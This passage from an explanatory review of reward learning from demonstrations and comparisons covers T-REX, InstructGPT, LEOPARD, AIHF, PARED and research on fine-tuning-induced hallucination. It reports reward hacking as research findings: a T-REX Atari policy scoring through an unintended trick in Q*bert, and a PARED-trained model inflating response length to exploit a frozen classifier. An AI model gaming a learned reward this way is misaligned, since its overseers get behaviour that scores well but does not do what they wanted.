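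The robot can also choose which kind of feedback to request. Jeon and colleagues tested this in simulated grid worlds, where a program requested either a demonstration or a comparison, whichever would rule out more reward functions. Demonstrations were the better choice early on, and comparisons later. Using both led to better behaviour than demonstrations alone and took fewer rounds than comparisons alone. However, the simulated people made no mistakes. The program also scored demonstrations by their average result and comparisons by their worst, which favoured demonstrations.

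### When the model of the person is wrong

Casper and colleagues' warning about assumptions applies to all these methods. The Boltzmann-rational model assumes that people are more likely to choose better behaviour than worse, but habits can reverse this. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) found that people preferred a car that drove significantly more defensively than they did, though they believed the style they chose was their own.

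*Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*, a Florida Atlantic University survey of 352 people, also found that most wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving. But people who trusted the technology expected a car to drive much as they do.

More demonstrations from an aggressive driver would make the robot more certain of the wrong reward. Lowering β makes the robot trust the demonstrations less, but the robot still doesn't learn that the driver wants something gentler. Comparisons can help because people judge the driving they see instead of their own. But when the demonstrations don't match what the driver wants, combining them with comparisons can produce a badly wrong reward estimate.

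Suppose the user in the worked example cares only about clearance but drives fast out of habit. The user demonstrates the fast trajectory and then, when asked, prefers wide to fast. If β is 5 for both responses, the probability the robot assigns to the false explanation that the user cares about both speed and clearance rises from one third to more than 99 per cent. A user who cared about both would give these conflicting responses only 1.4 per cent of the time, but the chance is about 1 in 24,000 under either of the other explanations, and Bayes' theorem only compares the available explanations with each other.

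Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, address what a robot should do when sources of information about a person's preferences conflict. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have said toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. At least one source is misleading, and the robot cannot tell which, so they argue that it should become less certain about what she wants.

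Krasheninnikov and colleagues' method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, starts with one reward function from each source. It simulates behaviour that follows the first function in some cases and the second in the rest, and finds a single reward function that would explain the mixture. Repeating this with different proportions produces a range of plausible reward functions. They prove that following any of these does no worse, by the person's true reward, than following the worse of the two original functions.

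They tested the method only in a toy kitchen. If one source indicates that Alice wants cake and the other that she wants toast, a sensible robot makes dough, which both require, and then waits for more information. The robot usually did this when using the method, although it sometimes did nothing. But dough can't be turned back into flour, so if both sources are wrong and Alice wants pasta, there is no flour left to make it. A more cautious version of the method keeps the flour but gets less done when the sources are right.

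### Learning from ranked, imperfect demonstrations

A demonstrator may also lack skill. Inverse reinforcement learning usually looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrations seem nearly optimal, so it tends to reproduce their faults. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces T-REX, which avoids this by ranking the demonstrations from worst to best and learning a reward function that explains the ranking. If the better demonstrations differ from the worse ones in some consistent way, reinforcement learning can go further in the same direction than any demonstrator did.

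For each of eight Atari games, the researchers used 12 recordings of play by partly trained policies and ranked them by score. This gives 66 comparisons between whole recordings, which T-REX turns into thousands of comparisons between shorter clips. In the best of three runs, the policy trained with T-REX outscored the best recording in seven of the eight games, and more than doubled that recording's score in four. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best recording scored 32, and 587 in Enduro, where the best recording scored 84. But it scored 0 in Hero, where the best recording scored 13,235.

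The method also worked despite many ranking errors. When crowd workers ranked the recordings, their majority judgments were right for 59 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best recording in five of the eight games. With recordings of human novices, ranked by score, it beat the best player in three of five games. It failed in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, which, like Hero, involve finding a way through a maze while pursuing several goals.

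T-REX can score highly without learning the right reward. In Q\*bert, the policy scored 32,346, against 800 for the best recording, by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appears in none of the recordings. The learned reward matched the real score poorly in that game. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for longer games than for winning ones. T-REX collects all its rankings before the policy starts to train, so they cannot correct such behaviour.

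## 2022 to 2026: language models, from training in sequence to learning from both at once

Most developers of language models use the two kinds of data in the same order as the Atari experiments. They first train the model to copy demonstrations, then train it with a reward learned from comparisons. The best-known early example is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

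### The standard sequence

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote the responses they wanted for roughly 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own responses to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the reward model had at least about 200,000 comparisons. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and a penalty kept the policy close to the model trained on the demonstrations.

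Contractors preferred the model trained on demonstrations to GPT-3, and they preferred the model trained on both demonstrations and comparisons to the one trained on demonstrations alone. When comparing the largest InstructGPT model with the original GPT-3, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time.

In this sequence, the demonstrations shape the starting policy but don't teach the reward model which responses are better. The reward model starts from the weights of the model trained to copy the demonstrations, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted its scores so that the demonstrations averaged zero, but neither step trains it to score a demonstration above any other response.

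The model can therefore later lose behavior that it learned only from the demonstrations. Suppose the contractors always mention a medicine's side effects. If all the responses in each ranking mention them too, the rankings provide no evidence that this matters. Reinforcement learning may then teach the model to leave them out because shorter answers score higher, and only the penalty for moving away from the copying model counteracts this. *Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) argues that a model inevitably forgets some of its first stage of training during the second, whichever kind of data comes first. It proposes training on both kinds together, with almost no extra computation.

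*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence as still standard, but the demonstrator is sometimes a stronger model instead of a person. UltraChat, a widely used set of demonstrations, contains 774,000 AI-generated training examples. In mathematics and programming, developers can also check answers automatically and reward the correct ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using only such checks, and the model mixed languages in its answers. For its main model, R1, DeepSeek added demonstrations and comparisons in later stages to improve the writing.

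### LEOPARD: ranking demonstrations above the policy's own behaviour

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, a method that keeps demonstrations in use by turning them into comparisons. LEOPARD ranks good demonstrations above everything the policy has done so far, and failed demonstrations below all of it. If someone has ranked the demonstrations against each other, LEOPARD uses that ranking too. A single reward model learns from these rankings and from ordinary comparisons throughout training.

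The probability of a demonstration $\tau_D$ outranking a set $A$ of other trajectories follows the Boltzmann-rational model:

$$P(\tau_D \succ A) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta R(\tau_D)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta R(\tau_D)\big)+\sum_{\tau\in A}\exp\big(\beta R(\tau)\big)}$$

LEOPARD sums only over trajectories it has on record, which avoids the impractically large sum in Jeon and colleagues' version. If β is 1, and the demonstration scores 2 while three of the policy's trajectories score 1, 0 and 0, the demonstration's probability of being chosen is 0.61. Training raises this probability by increasing the demonstration's score or lowering the others. As the policy improves, its new trajectories join the set, so the reward model has to find subtler differences between them and the demonstrations.

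Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated control tasks, with 16 runs for each condition. A program made the comparisons, with some random error, and the demonstrations came from policies trained on the true reward. The combined conditions had half as many comparisons and half as many demonstrations as the conditions with only one kind of data. The last column shows the usual sequence, inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations and then learning from comparisons, at the best of four training settings.

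| Task | Comparisons only | Demonstrations only | Both at once | Both in sequence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Half Cheetah | 4,960 | 5,020 | 5,650 | 1,540 |
| Cliff Walking | −252 | 580 | 670 | 1 |
| Lunar Lander | −163 | −34 | −140 | −1,720 |
| Ant | 1,510 | 3,000 | 2,630 | −766 |

LEOPARD beat training in sequence by a wide margin on every task. Some of its advantage came from the rankings of the demonstrations, which the sequential method could not use. The researchers also set the amount of data according to how much LEOPARD needed to do moderately well. In Cliff Walking, they excluded runs with extremely low scores, which removed 2 of LEOPARD's 16 runs and 7 of the 16 used to calculate the sequential method's score.

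Inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations alone did better than the full sequence on all four tasks, including Ant, where it scored 1,780. This is consistent with the second stage erasing what the first had taught, but the demonstrations-only runs also had twice as many demonstrations.

No mixture was best in every environment. Demonstrations alone scored highest in Lunar Lander and Ant, while good and failed demonstrations together, without comparisons, scored highest in Cliff Walking, with 883. Failed demonstrations lowered the score in most other cases. The best mixture included comparisons only in Half Cheetah. The gaps between demonstrations alone and demonstrations with comparisons are all within about two standard errors, so adding comparisons made no clear difference. The demonstrations came from a near-expert that does not get tired, which is a favourable case. Brown and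 colleagues suggest that LEOPARD would also suit language models, but they did not test this.

### AIHF: one objective for language models

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, developed a joint method for language models called Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF). It looks for the reward function $r$ that maximises

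$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{dem}}\big[\log \pi_r(y\mid x)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{comp}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The first term averages over demonstrations, each a prompt $x$ with a response $y$. The second averages over comparisons in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference in reward into the Bradley-Terry probability. The developer sets the weights $\gamma$ and $\alpha$. If $\gamma$ is zero, only the comparisons train the reward model, as in standard RLHF.

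The policy $\pi_r$ is the best one for reward $r$, given a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving away from a starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

This is again a Boltzmann-rational choice, now among all possible responses, with extra weight on those the starting model was already likely to give. There are too many possible responses to list, so AIHF alternates between two steps. In the first, the policy writes a response to a demonstrated prompt, and the reward model learns to score the demonstration higher than that response while also fitting the comparisons. In the second, reinforcement learning improves the policy on the updated reward.

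Li and colleagues use a simplified setting to explain why learning from both at once might beat training in sequence. In that setting, RLHF adds the reward implied by the demonstrations to the reward learned from the comparisons, regardless of how much data each is based on, while AIHF weights them by the amount of data. Suppose there are two possible responses, A and B. Of 100 demonstrations, 60 show A, but A loses four of five comparisons with B. The demonstrations give odds of 3 to 2 in favour of A, and the comparisons give odds of 4 to 1 against. RLHF multiplies these odds and chooses A 27 per cent of the time, so five comparisons outweigh 100 demonstrations. AIHF pools the 105 observations, of which 61 favour A, and chooses A 58 per cent of the time.

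Pooling is right only if a demonstration and a comparison are equally good evidence. If people write A out of habit but prefer B when they see both, the five comparisons are better evidence. The developer can weight the two sources differently, but has to know which is more reliable.

Zeng and colleagues tested the resulting reward model on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The AIHF model averaged 72.63 per cent, against 71.15 per cent for a reward model trained on comparisons alone.

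| RewardBench category | Comparisons only | AIHF | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat | 95.11 | 94.41 | −0.70 |
| Difficult chat | 56.58 | 55.37 | −1.21 |
| Safety | 63.69 | 63.98 | +0.29 |
| Reasoning | 69.22 | 76.75 | +7.53 |
| Average | 71.15 | 72.63 | +1.48 |

The whole gain comes from reasoning, and the average across the other three categories falls by about half a point. AIHF also trained its reward model on 208,000 demonstrations in addition to the same 61,100 comparisons, so the result does not show that demonstrations help more than an equal number of extra comparisons would. Although the method is named for human feedback, AI models wrote the demonstrations and chose the winners in the comparisons.

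In experiments with smaller models, Li and colleagues used human comparisons and took the preferred responses from 10,000 of them as demonstrations. Another reward model scored AIHF higher than standard RLHF across several ratios of demonstrations to comparisons.

### PARED: a reward from demonstrations alone

If demonstrations can train a reward model, a developer may not need comparisons at all. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) explore this possibility in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* with PARED, which uses demonstrations to learn a reward that a person can read and check.

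PARED describes each response with eight numbers covering its length, its mix of topics, and another AI model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier uses these features, their squares and their products to estimate the probability that a response is a demonstration rather than one the policy generated. The reward is the logarithm of that probability. As the policy changes, PARED refits the classifier to the policy's recent responses.

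The main experiment used a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, and 4,000 demonstrations written by GPT-5.1, half for adults and half for children. An AI judge compared each trained model with the original. The percentages exclude ties.

| Training | Wins with 4,000 demonstrations | Wins with 500 demonstrations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copying only | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED only | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Copying, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

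Copying had therefore not extracted everything useful from the demonstrations. With 500 demonstrations, PARED did better than copying, which suggests that a reward built on a few broad features needs less data, though it falls behind when demonstrations are plentiful. Results were less consistent on a second model, Gemma 3-4B. Copying followed by PARED won 61.8 per cent of the time, but copying followed by simply rewarding the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings won 75.9 per cent.

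Wiliński and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy won 82.0 per cent of the time when it was first trained to copy the demonstrations. The comparisons were made automatically by labelling each demonstration as better than a response from the policy. The study did not test comparisons made by people, so it does not show how much they would have added. PARED also still depends on another model's judgments for two of its features.

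The readable reward helped explain a case of reward hacking. When the researchers stopped refitting the classifier, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or parts of words), while the demonstrations averaged 532. The classifier's weights showed that it had learned to treat length as a sign of expert writing. The win rate after copying was only 58.1 per cent. With refitting, responses stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate was the 85.8 per cent in the table.

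In the Atari experiments, frozen reward models failed in a similar way, and new comparisons fixed the problem. PARED needed only new samples from the policy to compare with the old demonstrations. But this corrects only faults that show up in its eight features. A response that matched the demonstrations in length, topic and ratings but contained a false statement would get the same reward as they did.

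### What demonstrations cost

Zeng and colleagues say that demonstrations usually cost more than comparisons, but firm prices are scarce because leading developers rarely disclose what they pay. Figures for comparisons are easier to find. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), trained annotators spent 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues estimate about $1.30 per pair, based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers.

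Banerjee and colleagues paid one or two cents for each AI-generated comparison. At every budget up to $1,000, training on these comparisons matched or beat training on human ones. On helpfulness, training on human comparisons caught up for two of the three models tested, but only at $13,000. Splitting the budget between the two sources did not generally beat spending it all on the better one.

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, tested demonstrations against comparisons in more than 1,000 training runs on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They fixed the total number of examples and varied the share of each kind. Below 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone did best. With more data, shifting towards comparisons gave better results. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000 examples,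 three quarters of them demonstrations.

Raghavendra and colleagues counted each demonstration and each comparison as one example in this test, although demonstrations cost about twice as much as comparisons when they had an AI model generate both. At that ratio, the smaller set would cost less than a fifth as much as the larger one.

Training on comparisons alone worked badly in mathematics. The untrained model often answered in a word or a phrase, and even 10,000 comparisons did not teach it to set out its steps in the required format. Starting with demonstrations, using less than 10 per cent of the budget, improved results by 15 to 20 per cent. As in Montezuma's Revenge, comparisons became useful once demonstrations had given the policy a better start.

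*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) comes closer to measuring human effort. One of its authors wrote a few demonstrations and also judged 500 pairs of responses. Its method, DITTO, did better with the demonstrations than DPO did with the 500 pairs, even when the pairs came from a model already trained to imitate the demonstrations. At the speeds given in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, judging 500 pairs would take between 80 minutes and 42 hours, and a person could write several short texts in that time. But this was one person teaching a model their own style, and a writing sample conveys a great deal about style.

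None of these studies gave writers and judges the same number of paid hours and compared the resulting models. A developer deciding how to spend a budget for human work has to guess from counts of examples or the prices of AI-generated data.

### When the model overtakes the demonstrator

Writers can't demonstrate a better answer than they can write, though they may recognise one when they see it. Zeng and colleagues say this partly explains why models trained with a reward model usually beat those trained only to copy demonstrations. Using a stronger AI model as the demonstrator raises this limit, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to copy.

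Joint training does not remove the limit either. LEOPARD, AIHF and PARED all treat demonstrations as better than the policy's own responses, so they can hold back a policy that has become better than its demonstrator, as the margin loss did in Enduro. In LEOPARD and AIHF, but not PARED, comparisons can counteract this effect.

### Copying facts the model does not know

Suppose a writer answers a question about an obscure town from personal knowledge. If the model has never learned the fact, copying the answer trains it to state specifics it has no basis for. It might then do the same for other questions it can't answer.

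*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested this by varying the share of training examples that contained facts new to the model. The model had to answer questions without any text to consult. It learned the new facts much more slowly than examples consistent with its existing knowledge, and as it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion.

The slow learning suggests that repeated training on the same demonstrations is riskier than a single pass. Ouyang and colleagues made 16 passes because people rated the results higher, but raters who don't check every fact could miss this kind of damage. Even so, InstructGPT invented information in 21 per cent of responses, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. That test used tasks where the answer should come from a supplied text, so the result is weak evidence about facts recalled from memory.

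Later experiments suggest that training on new facts also damages a model's recall of old ones. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that training a model on facts about new individuals quickly worsened its recall of facts it already knew, well before it had learned the new ones. Mixing old facts into the training data only partly helped. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier evidence that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

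*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes much of the hallucination caused by fine-tuning to interference between similar names. After a model learned that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When invented places had codes for names, such as Loc_fcfb42, the model could learn many such facts without this effect. This result counts against the simplest version of the explanation that fine-tuning teaches a general habit of answering without knowledge, because that habit should have appeared in both cases.

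The paper offers two remedies. If the model needs to learn the new facts, the developer can use self-distillation, which trains it to stay close to its earlier outputs as it learns. If the demonstrations only teach a task or a style, the developer can freeze some of the model's parameters, which preserves performance on the task and reduces fabrication. The model then fails to learn the new facts, but this doesn't matter for most demonstrations of style.
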